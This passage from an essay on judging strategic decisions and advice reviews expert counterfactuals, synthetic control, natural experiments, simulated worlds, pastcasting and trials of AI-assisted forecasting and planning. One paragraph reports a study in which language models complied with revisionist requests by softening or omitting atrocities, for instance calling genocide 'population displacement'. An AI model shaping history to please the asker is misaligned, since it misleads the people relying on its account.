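Political bias could explain this, but a specialist might also have become a conservative after concluding that Reagan's policies worked. Tetlock acknowledges that he can't tell whether the politics or the conclusion came first. Either way, an evaluator who asks one expert what would have happened will learn a lot about that expert's existing views.

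General theories of history have a similar effect. In surveys of professional observers of world politics, Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts who were strongly committed to a general law of politics and liked firm explanations were especially likely to reject the idea that a famous event could easily have turned out differently. Someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably prevent war, for example, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war.

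Asking experts to imagine alternatives in detail can loosen these views, but it creates another error. In experiments on the missile crisis, Tetlock and Lebow asked some experts when a peaceful ending had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. The two sets of answers should mirror each other, and they roughly did. But when asked to consider specific ways the crisis could have turned violent, such as a collision between a Soviet submarine and an American destroyer, experts gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%.

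Suppose an expert gives a peaceful ending a 70% chance and all violent endings together 30%. If asked about each violent ending separately, the same expert might give a fight at sea 20%, air strikes on Cuba 15%, an invasion 15% and a nuclear exchange 5%. The violent endings now total 55%, and adding the peaceful ending brings the total to 125%.

Because the figures total more than 100%, some of them must be wrong, but the total doesn't show which ones. Hindsight bias may have made the first estimate of 30% too low, and thinking about alternatives can reduce that bias. An evaluator can use the detailed list to find neglected possibilities, then have the expert adjust the figures until they total 100%.

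Another check is to ask experts for counterfactuals that weaken their own side's case, since an expert who can't name any is probably defending a position. In *Skillful Backward and Forward Reasoning in Time*, Tetlock (2015) describes a liberal critic of Reagan who admits that the Soviet Union might have lasted longer without him, and a conservative admirer who admits that it might have collapsed anyway. Tetlock considers the willingness to make such admissions an important part of what makes superforecasters accurate.

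The political scientist Ian Lustick thought Tetlock had become too pessimistic, and argued in a 2010 reply that computer simulations could help with two problems. History happens only once, so it provides little to learn from, and people's biases make them poor learners. A simulation can produce thousands of alternative histories and apply the same rules to all of them. Researchers still have to write those rules. If they assume that Reagan's military spending weakened the Soviet economy, the Soviet Union will collapse sooner in the simulated worlds where he is president. But critics can find that assumption, change it and see how much the result depends on it.

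Tetlock has suggested testing forecasters on the outcomes we can observe. Before the invasion of Iraq, forecasters could have predicted what would happen with and without an invasion. Those who correctly predicted the sectarian violence that followed might also deserve more trust about what would have happened without the invasion. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that skill carries over only between similar questions, so someone who understands Washington may know little about Baghdad. The proposal also requires a government to collect the forecasts before it decides.

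### Building a substitute country

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the missing outcome from other countries' results. Synthetic control combines several countries that did not make a decision into a substitute for the one that did. Suppose a country reforms its pensions, and a researcher wants to know how the reform affected average income:

| | Two years before | One year before | Five years after |
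|---|---|---|---|
| Country that reformed | 100 | 104 | 105 |
| Donor country A | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| Donor country B | 110 | 116 | 121 |
| Half A and half B | 100 | 104 | 108 |

The researcher first chooses donors, which are similar countries that did not reform their pensions. A computer then finds weights, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the weighted average of the donors match the reforming country before the reform. In this example, half of A and half of B match perfectly. Five years after the reform, the weighted average is 108 and the reforming country is at 105, so the estimated effect is −3. A real study needs to match many more years before the reform, because many sets of weights could match two years by chance.

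The researcher then runs placebo tests. In one test, the researcher pretends that each donor country made the reform, builds a substitute for it from the other countries, and measures the gap. If countries that did not reform often show gaps as large as 3, the reform may have had no effect. In another test, the researcher pretends that the reform happened ten years earlier. A gap that opens before the real reform suggests that the mixture is a poor substitute.

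In 2015 Alberto Abadie, Alexis Diamond and Jens Hainmueller used this method to study German reunification in 1990, a rare and effectively irreversible decision. They compared West Germany with a mixture of 42% Austria, 22% the United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% the Netherlands, which closely tracked West German income per person before 1990. From 1990 to 2003, West Germany's actual income per person was lower than the mixture's by an average of about $1,600 a year, or 8% of West Germany's 1990 level.

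"Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method" estimated the effect of reunification on West Germany's GDP per person by comparing the country with a substitute, a weighted average of other countries. It then repeated the calculation for each of the 16 countries that could have been used in that average. West Germany had the largest gap from its substitute after 1990, relative to the gap before. If reunification had made no difference, West Germany would have had about a 1 in 17 chance (6%) of ranking first. No stronger result was possible with only 16 comparison countries, so this test could never have met the usual 5% limit on false alarms. The paper found no comparable gap when it repeated the analysis as if reunification had happened in 1975.

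In 2018 Stefan Klößner and colleagues reported that the results changed with the software and the order of the variables, because the original procedure for deciding which characteristics the mixture should match had more than one solution. The main estimate barely changed, but several of the checks meant to support it changed substantially. They also found that the result depended heavily on including the United States, whose economy did very well in the 1990s. If West Germany would not have shared in that boom even without reunification, the estimated cost of reunification is too high.

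Reunification may also have affected the donors, especially Austria, which trades heavily with Germany. If it harmed Austria's economy, the mixture would be too poor and the estimated cost too low. Anything else that affected Germany differently from the donors after 1990 would also appear in the gap as an effect of reunification.

Even a perfect estimate would not show that reunification was a bad decision. It covers only West Germans' incomes, so it omits what East Germans gained in income and freedom. It also compares reunification with no reunification, although leaders could have chosen a slower union or a less generous exchange rate for East German money. No country tried those options, so no mixture of donor countries can represent them.

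Other statistical methods have the same difficulty when the question is far from anything in the data. According to PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, Gary King and Langche Zeng found that many published analyses seem to depend more on their models' assumptions than on the historical record. For some important questions, the record doesn't contain enough information. A synthetic control can reveal this problem, because a researcher who can't find a mixture that matches the past knows to stop. For instance, no mixture of poorer countries can match the income of the richest one.

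### When chance decides

Chance sometimes separates similar cases almost as well as random assignment would. Whether someone tries to assassinate a leader depends on the country's troubles, but the attempt's success depends largely on luck. *Hit or Miss*, a 2009 study by Jones and Olken, compared successful attempts with failed ones. Countries were about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. Levy cites the study as strong evidence that individual leaders affect both institutions and war.

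Close votes can also help estimate what would have happened otherwise. In a 2015 study, Melissa Dell compared Mexican towns where President Felipe Calderón's party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. Calderón had begun a crackdown on drug gangs. The two groups of towns were similar beforehand, but drug-related violence rose substantially after the party's narrow wins. This is unusually good evidence about a security policy, though it applies only to closely divided towns and to violence in the years soon after the vote. The same method would not work for a single national vote for war, because there would be no other case to compare it with.

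### Which decisions these methods suit

| Method | What it needs | A decision that suits it | A decision that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoned counterfactual | Good records, a small change and a short chain of effects | Choosing a blockade over an air strike in a crisis | Founding an alliance that lasts for 70 years |
| Synthetic control | A result measured for years, and similar countries that chose differently | A pension reform or a new tax | A world war, which leaves few unaffected countries |
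| Natural experiment | Many similar cases that luck divided | Local policies that depend on close elections | A secret decision by one president |

None of these methods shows what a leader would have chosen without advice. The statistical methods take the choice as given and estimate what it led to. A reasoned counterfactual can at least address the question. To judge Grok's influence on the operation against Nicolás Maduro, for example, a critic could imagine that the chatbot was out of service on the day Trump wanted to ask it about Venezuela. This changes history very little, but the critic would then have to predict one man's choice. Harvey needed a book to argue that Gore would have invaded Iraq, and scholars still disagree. The effect of one conversation would be even harder to establish.

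Synthetic control can't help either, because no mixture of other leaders would have made Trump's decisions. If a chatbot broke down at random, comparing officials' work on days with and without it would show only its average effect, as would studying a permanent shutdown.

### Language models as judges of what might have been

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can reason about alternative histories. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 what-if questions about science, history and society from websites devoted to them. One question was how the world would differ if smartphones had never become common. Six models wrote free-form answers. Another model, GPT-5.4, broke each answer into causal steps and checked whether the answer clearly supported each one. It also scored how well the answer kept to the question's premise and covered the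 important mechanisms.

The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 64.6% overall. All six models did worse on history and society than on science and technology. On the causal steps, GPT-5.5 scored 72.8% for science and technology but 57.4% for history and society.

These figures measure how well a model explains its story, not whether the story is right. A false claim can pass the check on causal steps if the answer states it clearly. The judge also came from the same company as the winner and may have favoured the winner's style. Newer models have overtaken the leading ones in the test, so the scores are out of date, but the answers are still hard to judge. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) examined five tests of models' historical abilities and found conflicting assessments, some suggesting expert-level performance and others revealing dramatic failures of historical reasoning.

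Some literary scholars want to use AI models to run experiments on history. Data & Society's *Can We Run Experiments on History with AI?* describes one who asks how literature would have developed if a landmark book had never existed. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) argues that such simulations can support causal claims about history. But a model trained on the books a landmark novel inspired can't easily simulate a world without that novel's influence.

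The same problem affects political history, because modern models are trained on texts that reveal how events ended. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no instruction can fully remove the influence of those texts. A model prompted to advise Neville Chamberlain in 1938 has still been trained on texts written after the Second World War. The researchers therefore trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, only on texts from before a chosen date.

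An evaluator could ask such a model how a decision looked at the time, without the hindsight that affects nearly every human reviewer. But its training data would include only texts that survived and were digitised, and usually none of the secret papers that leaders read. Its answers would reflect what educated people were publishing, which may be quite different from what a cabinet knew.

Checking whether a model reproduces how people thought in the past is also hard. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), three experts judged whether passages written by models could plausibly date from 1914. Even after training together, they agreed only 79.4% of the time, which is moderate agreement after allowing for chance. They often had to do extra research before deciding.

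Models may also adjust history to please the person asking. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) tested whether models would comply with requests for revisionist accounts. The most common failure was to omit or soften the worst facts, such as by describing a genocide as "population displacement during conflict". A minister who asks a chatbot why an earlier intervention would have failed could get a fluent answer that leaves out the best evidence that it would have worked. An evaluator can check for this as in the bank case, by asking Tetlock's question about Reagan once as a conservative and once as a liberal.

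## Testing judgment in simulated worlds that can be rerun

In a computer simulation, researchers can check what would have happened under a different choice, whereas nobody can check whether Al Gore would have invaded Iraq. They save the simulated world just before a decision, run it forward with one option, then return to the saved point and run it with the other. By repeating this thousands of times, they learn how often each option succeeds. For a simulated hostage rescue, they would learn that one option succeeds 70% of the time and the other 50%, rates that a real government can only estimate.

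### A river in a computer game

Intelligence agencies review their failures to learn lessons, and each lesson assumes that a different approach would have worked better. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, hardly anyone had measured how often such lessons are right. IARPA set up the FOCUS programme to find out, and hundreds of people answered what-if questions about simulated worlds.

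Quartz describes the first round, which used four simulations. In Civilization V, a strategy game, computer players built rival empires. CritterWorld simulated the spread of species, ReconBlindChess was a variant of chess, and PurplePox simulated an epidemic on a fictional island. Good Judgment's team of 30 superforecasters answered 100 questions over a year. Two companies, Raytheon BBN and Charles River Analytics, entered teams with their own methods. The control group was made up of students training to be intelligence analysts.

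For one question, forecasters read a 57-page report on a game in which the Inca had become the strongest empire by turn 500, then estimated how the Inca would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. Ezra Karger, then an economics student, began with 50 practice games, which gave him 300 examples of how a civilization's population usually develops. Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, first reduced the report to about 200 words. Both then searched players' forums and debated with teammates to work out how much the river mattered. One argument was that a drought might help the Inca, because rivals would attack stronger neighbours first.

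### How reruns remove luck

IARPA's researchers could measure the river's effect by running the game many times with it and many times without it. Suppose the Inca win, meaning they finish strongest, in 70% of games with the river and 55% without it. If the researchers ran one game of each kind, then less than a third of the time the Inca would win only with the river. About half the time, both games would end the same way, and about one time in six the Inca would win only without the river, so the drought would seem to have helped. The estimate would typically be within about 7 points of the true 15-point effect with 100 games of each kind, and within 0.7 points with 10,000.

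Reruns also make it easier to compare forecasters. Suppose an event's true chance is 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 60%. Their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.01, which is hard to detect because luck affects both forecasters' actual scores. An evaluator who sees one outcome per question needs about 660 such questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simulation can produce that many outcomes by rerunning a single question.

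To judge a decision, an evaluator needs the average outcome over many reruns, because a leader can choose an option with better odds but can't control how chance plays out. The average does not show what would have happened in one particular game.

### Who did best

Good Judgment's team won the first round, scoring 0.6 standard deviations above the students. It won every round of three simulations and three of the five rounds of Civilization V. Raytheon BBN's team scored 0.37 standard deviations above the students. Its members were volunteers who had answered advertisements in Ohio and passed tests of intelligence and open-mindedness. Charles River's team did about as well as the students.

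Epidemiologists who had offered to advise the superforecasters also made their own forecasts for PurplePox. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, called those forecasts "way off". The superforecasters had proven records, long experience of working together and a careful method, so their win doesn't show which of these advantages mattered.

Later results are harder to find. IARPA says that FOCUS improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no scores. In *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021) say that research in simulated worlds supported the view that top forecasters give well-calibrated probabilities, but they also give no figures. Tetlock's *Vita* (2024) lists no title up to 2025 that reports the programme's results.

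In *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a poster from Raytheon BBN's project, Widmer, Summerville and colleagues had teams of three answer 18 questions each and tried several ways of combining their estimates. Including each person's earlier estimates as well as the final one helped slightly. Giving more weight to people whose teammates had confidence in them made the team slightly less accurate.

### Worlds with known causes

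DARPA, the US military's research agency, used simulations to test social scientists' methods. *The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes how four teams built simulated worlds about city life, financial governance, a hurricane and a geopolitical conflict. The builders knew exactly what caused what, because they had written the rules. Separate research teams had to work out those causes, predict events and recommend policies. They could request surveys or experiments, but a third team relayed all messages so that the builders couldn't give the answers away.

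The researchers were poor at finding causes. In the two teams that took every test, no more than 43% of the causal links a team proposed were real, and neither team ever found more than 27% of the real links. Their policy recommendations did better, with between 25% and 100% succeeding, depending on the world and the phase. But according to Naugle (2020), a recommendation only had to move the result in the desired direction to count as a success, which a random policy might do fairly often.

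The teams largely ignored their causal findings when they made predictions, so we can't tell from the programme whether understanding causes leads to better advice. But researchers gave some useful advice while misunderstanding most of what was going on in these worlds, so it is risky to judge an adviser by how convincing an explanation sounds.

### Copying a saved game

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems, using Freeciv, a free game similar to Civilization. A model reads a report on a game at turn 60, with about 300 lines of text and some maps, and forecasts what will happen 30 to 210 turns later. The test has 4,655 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240, and 2,310 questions that ask for a number.

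Nine models had complete results. Their average Brier scores, where lower is better, ranged from 0.220 for GPT-5.1 to 0.313 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The average across all nine was 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead and 0.264 for forecasts 210 turns ahead, so their most distant forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. On the numerical questions, where lower is also better, scores ranged from 0.283 for o3 to 0.590 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models answered questions about the current turn almost perfectly, so they had read the reports correctly. Newer models have since scored better than all nine.

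To test what-if reasoning, Lee and colleagues copied the saved game, changed one thing and let the copy continue. In one test they switched a civilization's government to a republic, and in another they gave it 500 gold. Each model made forecasts with and without being told of the change. All nine models predicted the altered game more accurately when told, with average gains of 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

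Models might react to the word "if" regardless of what follows it, so Lee and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its Brier score stayed almost the same, at 0.165 compared with 0.169. When the condition was a real change, the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360. The model was therefore probably responding to the change itself. But 0.360 is a very poor score, so noticing that a change matters is much easier than predicting its effects.

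Luck still affects the scores of these forecasts, because Lee and colleagues compare each one with a single continuation of the game. They propose averaging over many reruns in future. They also need a better human comparison, because in a pilot with ten people and 24 questions, the group's average forecast did no better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers.

### Games in which a computer grades every move

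Chess programs are so much stronger than people that they can grade a person's decisions one at a time. Suppose a program estimates that a player has a 60% chance of winning with the best move and 45% with the move the player chose. The choice lowered the player's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, whoever wins the game. For positions with seven pieces or fewer, computers have worked out every possible continuation, so the grade is exact.

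Ashton Anderson, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan used such solved positions in 2016 to study errors in millions of games. The difficulty of the position predicted mistakes much better than the player's skill or the time available did. If the same is true of governments, a leader's blunders may mainly reflect how hard the problems were.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a program to grade 5.8 million Go moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Decisions improved markedly after programs overtook the best humans in 2016, and players tried more new moves. Players may have memorised some of these moves, which would not help them in an unfamiliar position.

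AI help during a game can also hurt later play. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players, including 36 with master titles, play some games without help and others with one of two kinds of help. At critical moments, the program either showed them the best move or just warned them that the decision was important. Showing the move improved that decision most, but the players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. After a warning, they played better both on that move and later. Overall, players did better with either kind of help than with none.

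An evaluator who graded only the moves on which the program advised would have overestimated the value of showing players the move. For expert players, warnings alone gave more than 70% of the benefit of being shown the move. But a warning from a nearly perfect chess program is valuable because players learn from it that there is something to find, and no AI system can identify the critical moments of a banking crisis as reliably.

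### Forecasting the past

Pastcasting comes closest to replaying real history. An evaluator asks about past events, so the answers are available immediately, and withholds everything written after the forecast date. In 2025 the company FutureSearch built *Bench to the Future*, a test with hundreds of such questions. Each comes with tens of thousands of web pages for the AI system to search in place of the live internet.

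Pastcasting can show whether an adviser would have foreseen the results of the decision a government took, but not what the rejected option would have produced, because history records only what followed the option the government chose.

Its scores are also misleading if the forecaster already knows the answers. Suppose a model's true Brier score is 0.20, but it remembers what happened in one question out of ten and answers those perfectly. Its score improves to 0.18, so it would seem better than an equally skilled model that remembered nothing. Later knowledge can get in by several routes:

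| Route | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | A model asked about the risks of 2020 has read about the pandemic | Ask about events nobody could have predicted, and see whether it does better than chance |
| Search results | An old news page displays newer headlines beside the article | Allow searches only in an archive saved by the forecast date |
| Choice of question | In 2026, an evaluator scores the question "Will this government fall by 2030?" | Use only questions whose deadlines have passed |

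The date on which a question can be scored may also reveal its answer. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a government will fall before 2030. If the evaluator can already score the question in 2026, the government must have fallen, because nobody could confirm before 2030 that it had survived. Daniel Paleka and colleagues described this problem in a 2025 paper on the pitfalls of testing AI forecasters.

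Alejandro Lopez-Lira and colleagues found in 2025 that models could recall exact economic figures from before their training data ended, and that telling them to use only information available by an earlier date did not stop them from using this knowledge. Removing names from the questions gave little protection, because the models could often guess them from small clues.

Models trained only on text from before a chosen date, such as Ranke-4B, mostly lack knowledge of later events. Some can still get in through a misdated document or a modern introduction to an old book, and evaluators can check for it by asking about famous later events. Such models also learn from much less text, so a bad forecast may be due to weak reasoning rather than to the event being hard to foresee.

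### Whether the skill carries over to politics

Freeciv has fixed rules, and its computer players follow simple programs. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting these players may not carry over to human opponents, who adapt. The superforecasters' success in FOCUS is encouraging because it suggests that skill at forecasting real politics can carry over to games, but it doesn't show that people chosen for their skill at games would do well in politics.

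The direct evidence for AI models comes from comparing their rankings on simulated and real questions. Across 30 models, scores on the yes-or-no Freeciv questions had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on ForecastBench's questions about real data. With so few models, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of the agreement is probably because stronger models do better at most things. Lee and colleagues report that a general index of AI capability has a correlation of 0.48 with the Freeciv scores and 0.68 with the ForecastBench scores. If those figures applied to the same models, the correlation among equally capable models would be only about 0.16. A government choosing between two leading systems would learn little from their Freeciv scores.

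Real-world knowledge can even be a handicap in a simulation. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues took part in DARPA's programme and reported in *Does big data serve policy?* (2022) that familiar labels had misled them. They had assumed that simulated people would behave like real people, and looked for causes that weren't there. This may also help explain the epidemiologists' poor forecasts for PurplePox. An expert's bad result in a simulated world is therefore weak evidence of bad judgment about the real one.

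Simulations are more convincing as a way to find weaknesses that researchers can then look for in real data. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that, in games of Freeciv, more capable models made worse long-range numerical forecasts of things that grow fast and may suddenly collapse. These models raised their highest estimates to follow the growth, and those estimates were far too high when the growth stopped. The more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games, so an evaluator who used only the Brier score would have missed the problem.

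Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in Covid-19 cases, American house prices and hyperinflation. They had chosen those cases because the growth ended, which could exaggerate the effect. But the pattern also appeared in 1,339 records of measles seasons from 1928 to 1962, which were not chosen that way. It did not appear for influenza, which rose less steeply. When the researchers gave the models the country and start date of each Covid-19 series, the more capable models did better again. This may be because those models encoded more about epidemics or because they had memorized how the pandemic went.

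A simulation that imitates a real country can be used to inform policy instead of to test judgment. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Replication Materials for "The simulation manifesto"*, a simulation of Bangladesh's politics supported US policy-making in 2013. Rerunning such a model many times averages out the effects of luck but doesn't correct mistakes in its rules. Popper, Lempert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasts and decisions*, argue that when the future is too uncertain to forecast well, a simulation should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions. To judge this, an evaluator would have to compare the decisions of people who used the simulation with those of similar people who did not.

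## Trials of AI assistance in strategic tasks

Researchers can measure the effect of an AI adviser by randomly assigning who may use it, so that the people with and without it are alike on average. They have run such trials with forecasters, managers and small-business owners, on tasks far smaller than a war or a pension reform. Each trial needs a measure of decision quality, and several of the results would change under a different measure.

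### Forecasting with a language model

In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of that year, including the price of a dollar in roubles and how many migrants would cross the Mediterranean to Europe in December. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, gave some participants GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. Others got the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group used a weaker model that offered no forecasts, so the trial doesn't compare AI help with no AI.

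Two GPT-4-Turbo assistants, one designed to give good advice and the other bad advice, each made people's forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group's. A single question about the computing power of the Bitcoin network largely explains why the results were so similar. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The bad assistant may still have helped because most people know so little about the quantities being forecast that even a poor estimate is a useful starting point.

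A government that consults several people might use their median answer instead of relying on one person. The 2024 preprint of *AI-Augmented Predictions* also scores each group's median answers. The group with the bad assistant had the most accurate medians across all six questions, but the least accurate when the Bitcoin question was excluded.

Nearly a thousand people took part, but they all answered the same six questions. Users of the good assistant beat the control group on five of them. If each question were a coin toss, they would do at least that well 11% of the time.

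Few researchers have repeated the test with newer models. A survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), cites only one other trial of people forecasting with a language model's help. That trial, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), was a pilot with 78 participants in teams of three. Ming gave 14 of the 26 teams one of four models. Each team discussed ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and its members then forecast separately.

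| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

Ming emphasises the nine people who reasoned back and forth with the model, because they did better than any of the models alone. But Ming sorted people by working style only afterwards, and the nine also scored much higher than other AI users on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, so the style may not be what made them accurate. It is fairer to compare everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't. The average for all 42 AI users works out at 0.136, barely better than the 0.147 for people without AI.

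The models alone scored far better than either group, so a government that wanted only accurate forecasts would have done better to use a model without the people. Such trials now need to include AI alone as a comparison, because the best systems forecast about as well as superforecasters. The University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* tested whether people and models could predict which of two live crowdfunding projects would raise more money. The best human judges were right about three times in five, and the leading models did significantly better. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

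### Three hundred executives and one share price

In a 2025 experiment, more than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month later. They were then randomly assigned to discuss the forecast in small groups or consult ChatGPT alone. Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, reports that ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. The revised forecasts turned out to be less accurate than the original ones for ChatGPT users and more accurate for the discussion groups.

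Everyone forecast Nvidia's share price for the same day, so the comparison of accuracy rests on one outcome. If both groups had started at $140, the ChatGPT users' average forecast would have ended at about $145 and the other group's at about $138. The ChatGPT users' average would then have been more accurate at any final price above $141.50, and Nvidia's share price can easily move by more than $1.50 in a month. Asking 300 executives about 100 different shares on different dates would have made the comparison more reliable, which recruiting 3,000 executives to forecast the same price would not have done.

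One finding doesn't depend on the share price. ChatGPT users became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, while people in the discussion groups became less likely to. The researchers treated decimals as a sign of overconfidence. But the experiment had no group that both used ChatGPT and talked to colleagues, and no group that did neither, so the difference could come from the chatbot, the discussion, or both.

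### Ratings by experts

The results of most strategic tasks come too late for a trial to measure, so researchers often ask experts to rate a written plan instead. Csaszar and colleagues took ten business plans that entrepreneurs had sent to a European start-up accelerator and had GPT-3.5 write a version of each. Investors showed at least as much interest in the AI's versions as in the originals. The study tested AI as a substitute for entrepreneurs, and it measured only how much the plans appealed to investors, who often back companies that fail.

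Ratings can also rise when the thinking gets worse. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a trial of 758 management consultants in which those using GPT-4 gave more wrong answers but earned higher ratings. The trial also included tasks that suited GPT-4, and on those the quality of the consultants' work rose by 40%. Those tasks had no single right answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from better judgment and how much from better prose.

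*Beyond Black Boxes* describes a December 2024 trial in which researchers at Bocconi University and elsewhere tested Aristotle, an AI system they had designed to guide managers through a strategic problem. They asked 976 managers to plan a profitable start-up that would halve restaurants' food waste within five years. Each manager wrote a plan alone and estimated its chance of success, then revised it either alone, with GPT-4o in an ordinary chat window, or with a simplified version of Aristotle that also ran on GPT-4o. Two experts rated every plan before and after revision without knowing who had used AI. AI models also rated the plans.

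| Measure of improvement, compared with revising alone | GPT-4o | Aristotle |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's own estimate of success | +1.7 points | +3.3 points |
| Experts' estimate of success | +6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Experts' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.26 | −0.03 |
| AI models' estimate of success | +0.3 points | +0.5 points |
| AI models' rating of quality (1 to 5) | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Ordinary GPT-4o did better than Aristotle by the experts' ratings but worse by the managers' own estimates. The managers' estimates are the weakest measure, because people can become more confident in a plan that hasn't improved. Changes in their estimates had a correlation of only 0.21 with changes in the experts' estimates. But the experts' estimates were also guesses that couldn't be checked against results, because nobody founded any of these companies.

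*Beyond Black Boxes* draws a more favourable conclusion about Aristotle from the 184 managers with at least ten years of experience as managers. Experts rated these managers' plans 0.42 points higher when the managers had used Aristotle. That result is only just significant by the usual test (p = 0.046), and the researchers made 32 comparisons (two subgroups, two AI systems and eight outcomes), of which about one or two would look significant by chance. The paper also reports that these managers improved without inflated confidence, yet their confidence in their plans rose by 0.39 on a seven-point scale, more than in the whole sample. Perhaps the researchers think the better plans justify the extra confidence.

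In another trial, Bocconi University divided 1,053 first-year students into four groups, which got ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. The Aristotle trial would have benefited from a similar design. All of its managers watched a training video, so its results can't show whether the AI would have helped people who hadn't.

### Profits in Kenya and a verdict due in 2028

Nicholas Otis and colleagues measured revenue and profit, rather than opinions, in a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners received an AI mentor that ran on GPT-4 and answered through WhatsApp, and the others received a standard business guide. The mentor had no detectable effect on revenue and profit overall. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained about 15%, while owners of weaker businesses did about 8% worse.

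Regression to the mean can't explain this split, because the trial assigned the mentor at random. Experts rating the mentor's messages might have missed the harm, since advice that suits a thriving shop can hurt a struggling one. But revenue over a few months is a poor measure of decisions whose effects take longer to appear.

The Aristotle researchers have designed a second trial whose results will take longer to arrive. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record plans for experiments, calls for at least 400 managers in medical technology and biotechnology to judge a real company acquisition. Some use only web search, some also use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4, and some also use Aristotle. The researchers scheduled the sessions for April and May 2026.

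In October 2025, the researchers' main measures were experts' ratings of each manager's reasoning and the manager's own estimate of success. By April 2026, they had replaced the experts' ratings with a Brier score, which compares the managers' forecasts with what happens to the business. The company's board had set seven strategic objectives, which the researchers will check three years after the deal closed in November 2025, so the decisive scores can't be calculated before late 2028.

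This is a much better measure, but it has the same weakness as the Nvidia experiment, because everyone is judging one deal. In the food-waste trial, both AI systems made managers more optimistic. Suppose AI users give the acquisition a 70% chance of success and the others give it 60%. The AI users will have the better (lower) Brier score if it succeeds, 0.09 against 0.16, and the worse one if it fails, 0.49 against 0.36. Either result would be weak evidence of whose judgment was better. Seven objectives give somewhat more information than one, but they all concern the same business and will tend to succeed or fail together.

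### How accurate advice can make decisions worse

AI advice can lower the quality of a decision even when it is correct and the user is perfectly rational. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show this with a mathematical model of someone who receives advice, chooses how much further information to gather, and then acts. One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient:

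| Patient's condition | Share of patients | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 10% | 3 |
| Mildly ill | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment would be dangerous | 60% | −3 |

Not treating is worth 0. Without more information, treating everyone would average −1.2, so the doctor would treat nobody. With perfect knowledge, the doctor's decisions would be worth 0.6 on average (0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). Tests can provide some of that knowledge, but they take effort. Without AI, the doctor's best plan is to do some testing, which leads to decisions worth 0.364 before subtracting 0.244 for the effort of testing.

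Now suppose an AI system identifies every severely ill patient without error. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.3 when averaged over all patients (0.1 × 3). Treatment would harm two thirds of the remaining patients, and finding those it would help is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops testing. The mildly ill patients whom the tests would have found go untreated. Average decision quality falls by about 18%, from 0.364 to 0.300.

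The doctor is still better off, because the value of the decisions minus the effort rises from 0.120 to 0.300. Whether the advice did harm therefore depends on who makes the effort and who bears the consequences of the decision. A minister who hears from an AI system that an attack is unlikely may stop asking for intelligence reports. This would save the minister a weekend of reading, but the public would lose a chance to negotiate that one of those reports would have revealed.

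Chen and colleagues also prove that better advice can't lower decision quality when there are only two possible situations, such as a disease that is either present or absent. With three or more, better advice can first lower decision quality and then raise it, as the advice becomes good enough to replace the research it discourages. Their model doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but researchers could find out in a trial by recording what people look up after they receive advice. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, 39% of the people who used the AI asked it only one question, but the researchers didn't measure any other research these people may have done.

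### Freezing a strategy and scoring it later

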